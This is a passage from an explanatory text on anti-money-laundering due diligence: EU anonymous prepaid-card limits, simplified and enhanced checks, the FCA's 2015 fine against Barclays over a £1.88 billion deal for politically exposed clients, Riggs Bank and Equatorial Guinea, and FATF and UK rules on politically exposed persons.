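At the time of the attacks, the 2005 directive, as amended in 2009, still governed these cards, because member states had until June 2017 to put the 2015 directive into national law. The older rules were looser in most respects. When the Commission proposed to tighten the 2015 directive's exemption, most countries had not yet begun to apply it, so nobody could yet tell whether its limits would have made a difference.

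The 2018 directive reduced the amounts and added two restrictions:

| | 2005 directive, as amended in 2009 | 2015 directive | 2018 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card that cannot be reloaded | €250 stored; up to €500 for domestic payments if the member state chose | €250 stored; up to €500 for domestic-only cards if the member state chose | €150 stored |
| Reloadable card | €2,500 in payments a year | €250 stored and €250 in payments a month, domestic use only | €150 stored and €150 in payments a month, domestic use only |
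| Cash withdrawal or refund without the full checks | Less than €1,000 a year on a reloadable card | Up to €100 | Up to €50 |
| Remote payment, for example online | No separate limit | No separate limit | Up to €50 per transaction |
| Anonymous cards from outside the EU | No specific rule | No specific rule | Only if they meet equivalent requirements |

The 2015 directive's limit of €250 a month allowed €3,000 a year, more than the €2,500 the older rules allowed on a reloadable card. The directive was still stricter, mainly because it spread the spending over the year and confined it to one country. The 2018 limit lowered the yearly maximum to €1,800.

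Member states had to apply the new limits by 10 January 2020. The rule on non-EU cards followed on 10 July 2020. It binds the payment firms that process transactions for merchants, because EU law cannot easily reach card issuers outside the EU. Without it, a buyer could have avoided the limits by switching to an American card online. Member states may also refuse payments by anonymous prepaid card altogether.

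The new limits make it harder to arrange travel anonymously. A €90 hotel room booked online exceeds the €50 limit for remote payments, so the cardholder would have to identify himself. He could still pay anonymously at the hotel desk with a €150 card. Identifying the cardholders might not have done much to prevent the Paris attacks. Salah Abdeslam, one of the group, hired a car for the attacks in his own name, and his brother Brahim also used his own name to rent a house. A record of who bought the prepaid cards would probably have been more useful to investigators afterwards, and perhaps to an intelligence service that was already watching one of the buyers.

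### How people get round the limits

A limit on each card doesn't stop someone from buying several. To put €15,000 onto anonymous cards, a launderer would need 60 cards under the 2015 limit and 100 under the 2018 limit. He can send friends to different shops, and each shop sees only a customer buying a few gift cards. The issuer can see more, for example that 40 cards bought in one district within two days were all used at the same electronics website. This is why the EU kept the duty to monitor when it waived identification.

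A bank that knows its customers can apply the limit to each person instead of each account. If the Oaxaca trader opened three Level 2 accounts at one bank, the bank could recognise her name and date of birth and add up the deposits. The issuer of an anonymous product can't do this. Adding up deposits, like adding up linked currency exchanges, works only within one firm, unless the country has an identity number that lets banks compare records.

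Hired account holders, or money mules, defeat a per-person limit. They are real people with genuine documents, but someone else controls the money. Suppose a gang in Mexico wanted to move 500,000 pesos a month at the 2011 limits. It would need 37 people with Level 2 accounts or 11 people with Level 3 accounts. If each person charged 500 pesos a month, the fees would total 18,500 pesos (3.7% of the money) at Level 2 and 5,500 pesos (1.1%) at Level 3. A low limit makes laundering more expensive and forces the gang to rely on more people who might make a mistake or talk to the police. At Level 1 the gang would need 146 accounts but would not have to give anyone's name, so a very low limit has to make up for the lack of identification.

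These costs matter less to a terrorist, who is not trying to make a profit and may need only a few small payments. A limit that makes a product useless for laundering may therefore still let him rent a room with it.

The more useful restrictions limit how the money can be used. A ban on cash withdrawals makes the holder spend the money with merchants, who usually keep records. A ban on payments between individuals makes it harder to collect money from many cards in one place. Limiting a product to one country keeps it out of cross-border schemes and leaves a single supervisor responsible for it. For example, the Bank of Mexico's *Circular 2/2021* (2021) let banks issue prepaid peso cards to foreign nationals, but only for use within Mexico and with a maximum balance of 1,500 UDIs.

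All of these features also restrict honest customers. A migrant worker who wants to send €100 to her mother abroad can't do it with a card that blocks foreign transfers. A designer should therefore identify what the intended customers need to do and block the rest.

### Access and security

The World Bank's *Designing appropriate SDD measures* (2023) argues for lighter checks because customer due diligence can be expensive and raise the price of a service for people who are already outside the financial system. Due diligence can also exclude them completely if it requires identity documents or data they do not have, such as a birth certificate.

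The same concern about exclusion led FATF to revise Recommendation 1 in February 2025. In June 2025, it published updated *Guidance on Financial Inclusion and Anti-Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing Measures*, which is meant to help governments and firms bring more people into the formal financial system through proportionate, risk-based controls. Like FATF's other guidance papers, it is not binding, but a bank that simplifies its checks can cite it when a supervisor asks why a file contains so little, and a supervisor that wants full documents for a 300-peso account now has to argue against FATF's own advice. The guidance cannot be used to set a particular limit, because the right limit depends on local prices, wages and crime.

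The security case against simplified due diligence is strongest when the firm does not collect the customer's name. An investigator with an anonymous card number may have no lead except the place of purchase. If the firm has a name, even one it has not fully verified, it can link the customer's accounts, apply a single limit across them and answer a police request.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because most of the benefit to excluded people comes from dropping paperwork. The Oaxaca trader can easily give the bank her name but has trouble producing a utility bill, and a Level 2 account does not require a copy of one. The anonymous EU card is harder to defend on grounds of inclusion, since someone with two bank accounts can buy it as a gift or for privacy. Privacy is a legitimate interest, and a €150 limit leaves some room for it, but it is separate from access to finance.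 A sensible default for a basic account would be to record a name from the first day, ask for proof only when the amounts justify it, and monitor payments throughout.

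## Enhanced due diligence: Barclays and the £1.88 billion deal

The limits on a basic account restrict what a criminal could do with it, so a bank can check its holder lightly. Where the risk is higher, the bank has to add checks to the four ordinary measures. Barclays faced this higher risk in 2011, when it began to arrange a £1.88 billion investment for a group of extremely wealthy clients. All were politically exposed persons, meaning they held or had held a prominent public function, or were close to someone who did. Barclays applied weaker checks to them than to lower-risk customers. In November 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank £72 million, although it did not find that any of the money was criminal.

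### Signs of higher risk

FATF's Interpretive Note gives examples of factors that may point to higher risk and sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Factor | Why it may raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Unusual circumstances, such as a long and unexplained distance between the customer and the bank | The customer may be avoiding banks that know them |
| Customer | Residence abroad | The bank finds it harder to verify documents and to judge what income is normal |
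| Customer | A company or trust that only holds someone's personal assets | It has no trade, so the bank has no invoices to compare with the payments |
| Customer | Nominee shareholders or bearer shares | The share register may not show the real owner |
| Customer | A cash-intensive business | Criminal cash is easy to mix with the takings |
| Customer | An ownership structure too complex for the business | Extra companies cost money to run, so they should have a purpose |
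| Country | Weak controls against money laundering | Dirty money may already have passed through a local bank and look clean |
| Country | Sanctions or embargoes | The customer may be moving money for someone under sanctions |
| Country | Significant corruption or other crime | More of the money leaving the country is likely to be stolen |
| Country | Support for terrorism, or terrorist groups active there | Small, ordinary-looking payments may reach those groups |
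| Product or delivery channel | Private banking | It combines large sums with discretion and complex structures |
| Product or delivery channel | Anonymous transactions, which may include cash | The bank cannot connect the money to a person |
| Product or delivery channel | Remote dealing without suitable safeguards | An impostor can more easily use someone else's documents |
| Product or delivery channel | Payments from unknown or unconnected third parties | The bank has checked its customer but not the person who sent the money |

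Private banking and anonymous transactions are on the list because the products themselves carry risk, whoever uses them. Suppose a retired surgeon moves her savings from an ordinary bank to a private one. She is no more likely to be a criminal than before, but she can now use services that would suit a criminal. In its guidance on the risk-based approach, FATF makes a similar distinction between threats, which are people, objects or activities that could cause harm, and vulnerabilities, which are whatever those threats can exploit.

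Guidance by UK trade associations, which the FCA's *Final Notice* (2015) on Barclays reproduces in part, explains why private banking is vulnerable. Clients often have accounts in several countries, own assets through trusts and shell companies, and expect to move large sums quickly. They also expect discretion from their banker, and the more powerful ones may be unwilling to explain themselves. All of this can be legitimate, but it makes it hard for the bank to say what normal behaviour would look like.

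A bank can reduce product risk by changing the product. It could offer the surgeon an investment account that takes money only from her own current account and makes no payments to strangers, and it would then need to ask her fewer questions. These restrictions do less to reduce a risk that comes from the customer, such as a history of unexplained income, so the bank has to find out more about the person.

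The bank weighs these factors together unless a fixed rule applies. The Interpretive Note also requires a bank to examine, as far as reasonably possible, the background and purpose of complex or unusually large transactions that have no apparent economic or lawful purpose.

### The additional checks

When the risk is higher, the bank must monitor the customer more closely. The Interpretive Note gives examples of other measures, and the bank picks those that fit the risk.

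The bank can ask for more information about the customer, such as their occupation and total assets, search public records, and update the file more often. It can also ask in more detail what the account is for. Suppose a dealer in used aircraft parts, who lives abroad, wants an account for "general trading", which would cover almost any payment. If he says he expects about six purchases a year from two named airlines, for $200,000 to $500,000 each, the bank can compare his transactions with what he said.

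The bank can also ask the reason for a particular transaction. If the dealer sends $300,000 to a furniture seller, a bank that knows only the general purpose of his account can see that the payment is odd, but it needs him to explain it. The bank can then check his explanation against a contract or an invoice.

Closer monitoring means more frequent reviews, lower thresholds for alerts and more scrutiny of particular patterns. The bank might examine every payment the dealer makes above $50,000, but only payments of $250,000 or more by a company with a simpler business.

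The bank can require the first payment to come from an account in the customer's own name at another bank with similar due diligence standards. Someone who had stolen the dealer's passport would then also need control of his existing account. The payment is good evidence of identity but weak evidence of where the money came from, because the other bank may not have asked either.

The remaining measures are checking the customer's source of funds, checking their source of wealth and getting approval from senior management. These are the hardest to carry out well, and Barclays failed badly at all three.

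### Testing a claimed fortune

The source of funds is where the money in a particular transaction or account came from, while the source of wealth is how the customer came by everything they own. FATF's 2013 guidance paper *Politically Exposed Persons (Recommendations 12 and 22)* adds that, to establish the source of funds, a bank needs to know how the customer came to have the money, not just which bank sent it.

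For most higher-risk customers, the Interpretive Note suggests asking about the source of funds or the source of wealth. For foreign holders of public office, FATF requires both, because one answer can be satisfactory while the other is not. Suppose a minister deposits €600,000 from the sale of a flat and produces the contract. The contract explains the deposit, but not how she bought the flat on a salary of €50,000 a year. Conversely, an official who inherited a well-documented fortune may receive €2 million from a building contractor for whom he arranged a permit, and his inheritance does not explain that payment.

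Marta Kolar, an invented client, shows how a bank can test both. She lives abroad and wants to deposit €4 million with a private bank. She says she is worth €10 million, mostly from the sale of her packaging company for €11 million in March 2017, and that the deposit comes from that sale. The bank asks for documents and works out how much of her claimed wealth they support.

| What Marta says | What the documents show | Wealth explained |
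|---|---|---|
| She sold her company | She owned 60%, or €6.6 million of the price. €1 million of her share depended on profit targets that the company missed, and her tax return shows €1.4 million in tax on the sale. | €4.2 million |
| She saved from her salary and dividends | Tax returns for 2005 to 2017 show €1.9 million after tax. The bank estimates that she spent €1.1 million of it. | €0.8 million |
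| She inherited a flat | The probate record and land register confirm the inheritance. She sold the flat in 2014 for €0.7 million after costs. | €0.7 million |
| Her investments grew | Statements since 2017 show the gains after tax. | €1.3 million |
| **Total explained** | | **€7.0 million** |
| **Total claimed** | | **€10.0 million** |
| **Unexplained** | | **€3.0 million** |

The sale agreement and the tax return show that her own gain from the €11 million sale was only €4.2 million. A newspaper report of the sale would have made her claim look credible.

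The bank then looks at the account from which she will send the €4 million. Its statements show €2.8 million from the buyer of her company in March 2017. The other €1.2 million came from a trading company she has not mentioned, and it arrived in June 2015, 21 months before the sale. Her explanation is therefore wrong for 30% of the deposit. If she can prove that the €1.2 million was, for example, the taxed profit on a plot of land, the unexplained part of her wealth falls to €1.8 million.

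The remainder doesn't prove a crime. Marta may have exaggerated her wealth to impress a private bank, or lost the papers for an old investment, and few people could account for every euro they have earned. The estimate of her spending could also be wrong by several hundred thousand euros, but that cannot explain €3 million, so the bank has to ask her about it.

FATF accepts that banks often have to rely mainly on the customer's own declaration. It expects them to take the lack of verification into account, and never to disregard a discrepancy with other sources such as land registers, company registers and the asset declarations that many countries require of officials. It also warns against accepting wealth because people in the customer's position usually have it. If everyone knows that ministers in a certain country are rich, a banker may find nothing odd about a minister with €10 million.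 The minister's own salary, businesses and family property have to account for the money. Otherwise, widespread corruption would make corrupt wealth look normal, and customers from the most corrupt countries would raise the least suspicion.

### What Barclays agreed to

The FCA did not name the clients or criticise them. Barclays had classed them as "Sensitive PEPs", its own category for politically exposed persons with a greater exposure to bribery or corruption, for example because of their country, rank or industry. The clients wanted an investment that would pay a specified rate of income for several decades and fully guarantee their capital. Barclays put the money into notes backed by warrants and other companies' bonds, with offshore companies in between and a trust to hold the proceeds. It was the largest deal of this kind that Barclays had done for individuals. Its staff called any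 deal above £20 million an "elephant deal", and this one was 94 times that amount.

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2007 required Barclays to get approval from senior management, take adequate measures to establish the clients' source of wealth and source of funds, and conduct enhanced monitoring afterwards. Barclays' own procedures added a yearly review to decide whether to keep each client of this type.

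The clients also wanted secrecy. Barclays promised to pay them up to £37.7 million if it revealed who they were, and it kept their names off its computer systems. It decided that its usual procedures did not suit such a confidential deal involving so many of its offices, and gave the work to a small team.

Barclays did not replace the procedures it had set aside with anything equivalent. It chose to ask for information only when absolutely necessary, because it did not want to "irritate" the clients, and one senior manager wanted to "race this through". The FCA did not object to confidentiality as such. A small team can carry out full checks, and some of the bank's most sensitive clients probably had good reasons to want a small team.

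### What Barclays left out

Barclays obtained a brief oral explanation of why one of the clients was investing, and the FCA found no adequate explanation for the others. Staff needed to know whether the clients were, for example, providing for their families or holding the money for someone else, even though the understandable wish for a guaranteed income over several decades may have made the purpose seem obvious.

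**Source of wealth.** The only explanation on file was "landholdings, real estate and business and commercial activities". This describes almost any rich person, and no document could contradict it. Marta's claim was testable because she named a company and a date. Barclays supported the explanation with printouts from public web pages, which did not reliably show the size or origin of the clients' wealth. It could have asked for property titles or audited accounts, or commissioned a report from an outside investigator. It often did this for other clients in the same category, but the senior managers on this deal did not consider it.

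The money arrived in more than 20 transfers. Barclays had expected the transfers to show the clients' names and intended to rely on this as proof of the source of funds. The names were missing, and Barclays did not challenge the omission. It accepted letters that arrived after the money and vouched for it in very general terms. When the transfers arrived, Barclays could not be sure which accounts they had come from, how long the money had been there or how the clients had obtained it. A first payment from an account in each client's own name would have shown where the money came from, and bank statements could have shown how long it had been there. To establish how the clients had obtained it, Barclays needed evidence of the investments or businesses that had produced it.

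**Reasons for transactions.** Under an early plan, one of the clients, whom the FCA calls Client A, would have taken part of the proceeds without contributing any capital. The clients told Barclays that this was payment for services. Barclays asked what the services were and prepared a list of questions. At a later meeting, the clients agreed that Client A would contribute capital in proportion to Client A's share of the proceeds, and Barclays dropped the questions. The new plan looked more normal, but it made the questions more important, because Barclays now needed to know where Client A's capital came from. If another client had supplied it, that client would still have been paying Client A, in a different form. The FCA does not suggest in its notice that this happened, but Barclays could not rule it out.

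The clients also asked Barclays to pay several tens of millions of US dollars to a third party, but withdrew the request when Barclays asked why. The FCA thought that Barclays should have considered whether the clients' reluctance to explain the payment was itself a sign of higher risk.

Barclays negotiated changes to the trust deed about who would ultimately receive the proceeds and when those people could change. It never obtained a full copy of the deed, so it could not confirm that the clients had made the changes. It also promised one of the companies in the structure a line of credit of up to 60% of the value of the invested assets, which would be about £1.13 billion on £1.88 billion. Lending against a client's own assets is common in private banking, but it can be used to launder money very efficiently. The client receives clean money from the bank, and if the client never repays the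 loan, the bank keeps the dirty assets.

**Monitoring.** Banks compare their customers' names every night with lists of people under sanctions or court orders. Barclays could not do this for names it had kept off its systems, and it arranged no adequate manual check. If a court had frozen a client's assets, Barclays might not have noticed. It monitored the transactions automatically, but it had not adjusted the alert threshold to the activity it should have expected, and several very large payments set off no alert. Better software would have been of limited help, because Barclays had not found out what the investments were for and so had no sound basis for deciding which payments were unusual.

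Barclays kept some of the records on paper in a safe it had bought for this purpose. Few people at the bank knew that the safe existed or where it was, and when the FCA asked for the due diligence file, Barclays could not produce it promptly.

Barclays gathered the missing information only after the FCA raised the matter, and finished in November 2014. The FCA made no finding that Barclays had facilitated financial crime, or about where the money came from. The case is therefore not evidence that the omitted checks would have caught anyone. Even if the money was legitimate, Barclays broke the rules by accepting it without knowing enough about it.

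### When senior approval is a real check

Barclays normally required two approvals for a politically exposed person. The front office (the staff who deal with clients and bring in revenue) had to confirm that the client was correctly identified, had a good reputation and had a legitimate, documented source of wealth. Compliance staff then had to confirm that the front office had classified the client properly and agree to its decision to go ahead.

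Requiring two approvals is sensible in principle. A banker who has spent months with a client knows things that are not in the file, but also has the most to gain from the deal. A compliance officer knows less but has less to gain. If both must approve, the bank can use the banker's knowledge without relying on the banker's judgement alone.

In the £1.88 billion deal, front-office managers relied on Legal and Compliance, and vice versa. Interviewees gave the FCA five different names for the people who had given part of the front-office approval. The managers recorded as approvers in the bank's system did not know they had been recorded, and did not accept that they were responsible. They did not know who the clients were and assumed that Legal and Compliance had assessed the risk. Legal and Compliance confirmed that the clients' wealth was legitimate only after the money had arrived, and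 without knowing about relevant issues that had come up in the negotiations.

By then, withholding approval could no longer keep the money out. If compliance had found a problem, Barclays would already have handled the funds, and sending them back might have given a criminal a payment from a respected British bank. Approval has to come while the bank can still easily refuse. Banks also have good reason to collect documents before anyone negotiates fees, because staff who have worked on a deal for six months will find it harder to give up.

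The approver also needs enough information to decide whether to refuse. FATF lets each bank set the approver's exact rank but expects the approver to understand the bank's controls and the customer's particular risks. It also recommends that those involved record the decision in writing. A manager who doesn't know the client's name can judge whether a deal is profitable but not whether the client is corrupt. A director with 400 approvals a year may therefore be a weaker check than a less senior manager who has read the file.

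The approver's decision depends heavily on what the banker's paper includes. From the same file, Marta Kolar's banker could write either that she is "a successful entrepreneur with wealth of about €10 million, sale agreement on file", or that the documents account for €7 million, €3 million is unexplained, and €1.2 million of the deposit arrived before the sale it supposedly came from. An approver who gets the first version doesn't see these problems and can only decide whether the bank wants her business. The FCA's *Banks’ management of high money-laundering risk situations (2011)*, a chapter of its handbook, lists failing to give approval committees a balanced view of the risk as poor practice.

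That chapter draws on visits to 27 banking groups by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor. The FSA found that around three-quarters of the banks in its sample, including most of the major ones, were not always managing high-risk customers effectively. According to JD Supra, which publishes notes by law firms, some banks seemed unwilling to turn away very profitable clients even when the risk of handling criminal money looked unacceptable. The FSA published its findings in June 2011, about a month into the period for which the FCA later penalised Barclays.

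The FCA also treats it as poor practice to consider a customer's reputational risk instead of the risk of money laundering, and FATF tells supervisors to make sure that firms understand the difference. A notorious politician with a modest, fully documented pension, for example, may embarrass the bank but present little risk of laundering. A secret £1.88 billion deal is less likely to embarrass the bank because few people know about it, but the same secrecy makes laundering harder to detect. An approval committee that mainly considers bad publicity could therefore accept the client with the higher laundering risk.

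Barclays usually referred complex deals and politically exposed clients to a risk committee, had its own specialists investigate them, or commissioned an outside report. The committee never considered this deal collectively, although some members knew about it and had helped negotiate it. Confidentiality is a weak explanation, since these members could have met without revealing the names to anyone new. A committee review might have helped, but these members might not have been very independent because they had already worked on the deal.

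Approval is more likely to be a real check when someone whose pay does not depend on the deal can refuse it, and when the banker must write down what he knows about the client. The FCA recommends rewarding relationship managers partly for good compliance, and criticises banks that charge business units for intelligence reports, because the charge discourages the units from ordering them.

Outsiders find it harder to tell whether approval is working. A committee that has never refused a client may be a formality, or staff may be dropping hopeless applications before they reach it. The papers it sent back, the conditions it attached and the reasons it wrote down are better evidence than the number of refusals.

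### The penalty

The FCA first took away the £52.3 million in revenue that Barclays had earned from the deal. It then calculated a separate penalty from the same revenue:

- It rated the breach at level 4 of 5 for seriousness, which meant 15% of £52.3 million, or £7.845 million.
- It added 20%, mainly because Barclays had ignored a good deal of published guidance and had a poor disciplinary record. Its cooperation counted in its favour. This brought the figure to £9.414 million.
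- It multiplied the result by three, to £28.242 million, because it thought that the smaller sum would not deter Barclays or other banks.
- It took off 30% because Barclays had settled early, which left £19.7694 million.

The total was £72,069,400. The settlement discount did not apply to the £52.3 million, so Barclays could not keep any of that revenue by settling.

Barclays paid £72.1 million, about 1.4 times the £52.3 million in revenue it had earned. A bank that looked only at revenue and the expected fine would expect to come out ahead if it thought its chance of being caught was below about 73%. The real threshold is lower, because revenue is not profit and being caught also brings legal costs, years of extra work and bad publicity. But Barclays did not find the failings itself, and if other banks miss theirs too, the chance of being caught may be low. A manager who approves a client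 mainly for the revenue may therefore be making a reasonable bet from the bank's point of view, which is why the law requires the checks to come first.

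## Politically exposed persons and customers from listed countries

UK law required Barclays to apply enhanced due diligence to its clients in the £1.88 billion deal because it required this for people in their position. For most signs of higher risk, the bank decides whether enhanced due diligence is needed, but two FATF Recommendations make extra checks mandatory. Recommendation 12 covers anyone who holds or has held a prominent public function in a foreign country, and Recommendation 19 covers customers from certain countries that FATF names.

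### Riggs Bank and Equatorial Guinea

Equatorial Guinea, a small state in Central Africa, began earning large sums from oil in the mid-1990s, but most of its people remained poor. Its president, Teodoro Obiang Nguema, had taken power in a coup in 1979, and his relatives held several of the most important government posts. In July 2004 a US Senate subcommittee published its investigation into Riggs Bank in Washington, where the government and the president's family kept much of their money.

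Riggs had opened more than 60 accounts for the government, its officials and their relatives since 1995. By 2003 these accounts were the bank's largest relationship, with deposits of between $400 million and $700 million at a time. Riggs helped the president set up an offshore company, and over three years it accepted nearly $13 million in cash, sometimes as much as $3 million at once, for accounts that he and his wife controlled.

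Foreign oil companies paid money they owed the state into a separate government account at Riggs. Withdrawals needed two signatures, one from the president and the other from either his son, who was the minister of mines, or his nephew, who was a senior treasury official. The second signature gave little protection against theft because all the signatories belonged to one family. Riggs sent more than $35 million from this account to two companies it knew almost nothing about, whose accounts were in countries with strict bank secrecy. The subcommittee suspected that the president controlled at least one of the companies.

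A president who takes his country's oil money is less likely to be investigated than a cashier who steals from a supermarket, because the police, the prosecutors and the ministry that keeps the accounts all work for him. A foreign bank may never receive a complaint about him, and a search for criminal convictions will find nothing. The bank's own questions about where the money came from may be the only independent check that he cannot stop.

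The case is weaker evidence that public office predicts crime. Riggs knew who its client was, and the cash, the offshore company and the unexplained transfers should have led to a high rating even if he had been a private businessman. But Riggs did not class the accounts as high risk until late 2003, when they were its most valuable business. A fixed rule is useful mainly because it takes the decision away from a bank that has a strong incentive to rate the risk too low.

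Supervisors still have to enforce the rule. US law had required closer scrutiny of private accounts for senior foreign officials since 2002, and federal supervisors had known about weaknesses in Riggs's controls for years without forcing the bank to fix them. In January 2005 Riggs pleaded guilty to failing to report suspicious transactions and agreed to pay a $16 million fine. Another bank, PNC, bought Riggs a few months later.

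### Which officials the rule covers

FATF made extra checks on foreign politically exposed persons (PEPs) mandatory in June 2003. In February 2012 it extended the requirements to domestic PEPs and to senior figures in international organisations, partly to match the United Nations Convention against Corruption.

The definition covers heads of state and government, senior politicians, important party officials, senior government, judicial and military officials, and senior executives of state-owned companies. In international organisations it covers directors, deputy directors, board members and people in equivalent positions. It leaves out middle-ranking and junior staff everywhere. What separates a foreign PEP from a domestic one, as FATF explains in its guidance, is the country that gave the person the job. Nationality and place of residence do not matter for this purpose. A bank in Lisbon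 would therefore classify the following customers like this:

| Customer of a Lisbon bank | Category | Enhanced checks under Recommendation 12 |
|---|---|---|
| A Portuguese citizen who sits on the supreme court of Cape Verde | Foreign PEP | Always |
| A Brazilian citizen who runs Portugal's state railway | Domestic PEP | Only if the relationship is higher risk |
| The deputy director of a United Nations agency | International-organisation PEP | Only if the relationship is higher risk |
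| A customs inspector at a foreign port | Not a PEP | None, but the bank may find her higher risk on other grounds |

If the Brazilian railway executive became a minister in Brazil, he would also be a foreign PEP, and the stricter rule would apply.

The bank has to search harder for foreign PEPs than for domestic ones. It needs a system for finding foreign PEPs, which may combine questions to customers, risk criteria and its own research. For domestic PEPs, it can start from the information it has already collected, and if the relationship looks low risk, it need not investigate further. For example, if a woman who works at Portugal's health ministry opens an account at a Portuguese bank and uses it only for her salary, the bank need not determine whether she is senior enough to count as a PEP. FATF notes that in practice banks often use one procedure for everyone.

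Many banks buy commercial databases of PEPs, but FATF doesn't require them or accept them as sufficient. A database may miss a minister appointed last week, or confuse an electrician with a general who has the same name. If the bank still has doubts after such a match, it has to keep investigating until it can reach a reasonably clear decision.

The rule also covers beneficial owners and existing customers. If Carla Weiss, who owns 30% of Calder Tiles through Northmoor, became finance minister of a country other than Ireland, Calder's Irish bank would need a senior manager's approval to keep the account, even if Calder's business stayed the same. The bank would also have to monitor the account more closely and establish Carla's source of wealth and source of funds. It might ask Ana, who runs the company, how Carla paid for her shares.

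An exchange office doesn't have to find out whether a tourist changing €200 is a minister, because it need not look for PEPs among occasional customers whose transactions are below the thresholds for due diligence. But if a customer hands over a diplomatic passport that shows he is a PEP, the office cannot ignore it.

### Relatives, associates and former officials

Recommendation 12 applies the same requirements to PEPs' family members and close associates. An official who takes a bribe has good reason to keep it out of an account in his own name. The Senate subcommittee found that an American oil company had rented property in Equatorial Guinea from a 14-year-old relative of the president.

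FATF defines family members as people related to a PEP by blood, marriage or a similar partnership, and close associates as people closely connected to a PEP socially or professionally. It does not set a limit on how distant a relative can be. Its guidance acknowledges that the relatives with influence may be few in one culture and include a whole clan in another, so a bank that applies one list of relatives everywhere will include people who hardly know the official and miss others who hold his money.

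An official's friends are harder to find than relatives because no public register lists them. A bank is most likely to notice a close associate when he owns a company with the official or when a newspaper has written about them both. An associate who has never done business openly with the official will probably pass as an ordinary customer.

FATF's definition also includes people who have left office and sets no date on which the status ends. According to the guidance, the bank should judge how much influence the person still has, how senior the post was, and whether the person's new work relates to it. A former energy minister who now advises companies on licences from her old ministry may deserve the same attention as before. If she has instead spent six years teaching physics at a school, the bank can reasonably treat her as an ordinary customer.

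Riggs also held between $4 million and $8 million for Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, who gave up the presidency in 1990 but commanded the army until 1998. Riggs's file on an offshore company he owned didn't name him, and described the owner as a "retired professional" who had had a successful career. This was accurate in a way, but it omitted the political and military roles that were relevant to where the money might have come from.

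Some national laws set a minimum period instead. In the UK, enhanced checks continue for at least twelve months after a PEP leaves office, and longer if the risk justifies it, but checks on relatives and close associates end as soon as the PEP leaves. A fixed period is easy for banks to apply and for customers to understand. It would be a poor safeguard on its own, because a minister who awards a contract in her last week could arrange to be paid for it after the period ends.

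### The UK's own politicians

The UK originally required extra checks only on foreign PEPs. In 2017 it extended them to all domestic PEPs, whatever the risk of the individual relationship, which went further than FATF requires. MPs and members of the House of Lords complained that banks sent them long questionnaires, delayed simple transactions and questioned their spouses and children about money. According to press reports, the online bank Monzo refused an account to Jeremy Hunt, an MP who later became finance minister.

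The complaints became a national issue in the summer of 2023, when Nigel Farage, a former member of the European Parliament and a leader of the Brexit campaign, revealed that the private bank Coutts was closing his accounts. He suspected that his PEP status was part of the reason, and said that several other banks had turned him down. Internal papers he obtained from Coutts discussed his political views and the risk to the bank's reputation. Coutts's owner, NatWest, commissioned a review by the law firm Travers Smith, which later concluded that the decision was lawful and mainly commercial, though his views had also played a part. Farage rejected the review's conclusions.

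The Coutts dispute is therefore a poor example of what the PEP rules require. It did prompt politicians to compare their own experiences. Parliament was already changing the law: an Act passed in June 2023 required the government to soften the treatment of domestic PEPs and the FCA to review how firms dealt with them.

Since 10 January 2024, UK firms have had to start by assuming that a domestic PEP presents a lower risk than a foreign one. If they find no other factor that raises the risk, they must apply less extensive enhanced checks than they would to a foreign PEP. The same applies to the relatives and close associates of domestic PEPs. A bank might accept an MP's published salary and register of interests as evidence of her wealth, but ask a foreign minister for tax returns and sale contracts. The UK rule is still stricter than FATF's, because UK firms cannot skip the enhanced checks,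 while FATF requires none for an ordinary relationship with a domestic PEP.

In July 2024 the FCA reported that most of the firms it reviewed did not subject PEPs to excessive checks, and that none had a policy of refusing them because of their status. It also found that some firms defined PEPs more broadly than the law does, were slow to reclassify people who had left office, or explained their requests badly. These findings are milder than the politicians' complaints, but both may be accurate. People who had no trouble with their bank had little reason to speak up in parliament. A review of policies would also probably miss a bank that turns down a PEP and gives a commercial reason.

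The FCA revised its guidance in July 2025, partly to give firms more freedom over which senior person approves politically exposed persons as customers. A bank that used to send every MP's account to the same officer can now divide those approvals among several senior people.

### Whether status is a good trigger

The best argument for a rule based on status is that the usual evidence is missing when the suspect is powerful. A bank in Geneva may not know what a foreign general earns, and if he has influence over the courts, the bank is unlikely ever to read about a conviction. His position is one of the few relevant facts it can establish from outside. The rule also makes it easier for the bank's employees to question him, because they can say they ask every foreign official the same thing instead of explaining why he looks suspicious. A supervisor can also compare a list of ministers with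 the bank's customers and check whether anyone examined the wealth of those who appear on both.

However, most PEPs are honest, and the rarer the dishonest ones are, the more hours a bank spends on checks per dishonest customer. Suppose that one foreign PEP in 50 and one domestic PEP in 1,000 brought stolen money to a bank, and that full enhanced checks took ten hours per customer. The bank would spend 500 hours checking foreign PEPs for each one who brought stolen money, and 10,000 hours checking domestic PEPs. The real rates are unknown and vary widely between countries, but a gap like this would justify treating the two groups differently.

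Whether an office is foreign or domestic is only a rough proxy for that difference in risk. A Norwegian minister who banks in London always gets the enhanced checks. A minister in a very corrupt country who banks at home gets them only if the local bank considers him higher risk, and that bank may be the one least able to refuse him. FATF tells banks in markets with known corruption to consider whether domestic PEPs expose them to more risk than foreign ones, but a bank owned by the minister's brother probably won't consider this carefully. The rule also misses lower-ranking people who have many opportunities to take bribes. A hospital's purchasing manager could take more in bribes than a judge on the constitutional court, but a bank will identify her as higher risk only through its general risk assessment.

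A column in Spear's, a magazine for wealthy readers, calls FATF's approach to PEPs "distinctly arbitrary", but customers with less money may suffer more from it. If the yearly review of a PEP costs a bank £400, the bank loses money on a minister's student son whose account brings in £30 a year. The same cost is minor for a minister who invests £5 million. A bank that looks only at profit will therefore close the son's account and keep the minister's, although the minister's account could be used to do far more harm.

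FATF describes its PEP requirements as preventive and says that refusing someone simply for being a PEP contradicts Recommendation 12. The Council of Europe also says the measures are not meant to keep PEPs from financial services. But a bank can nearly always find another reason to refuse an unprofitable customer, so these statements probably help PEPs less than cheaper checks would.

Status is more useful as a reason to ask a customer questions than as evidence of the answers. Mandatory questions seem justified for senior foreign officials, because such officials could steal large sums and nobody else may be in a position to ask. The case for mandatory questions is much weaker for a domestic politician's adult children. FATF's distinction by risk suits them better than the UK's universal requirement, even in its softened form.

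### Customers from listed countries

Recommendation 19 requires enhanced due diligence for customers, including banks, from countries for which FATF calls for it. Its lists have three different effects. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) sets out the position after the update of 30 October 2026:

| FATF's position | Countries | Effect on due diligence |
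|---|---|---|
| Call for countermeasures | Iran and North Korea | Enhanced checks, plus restrictions that governments impose |
| Call for enhanced due diligence | Myanmar | Enhanced checks in proportion to the risk |
| Increased monitoring (the grey list) | Vietnam and others | No automatic enhanced checks |

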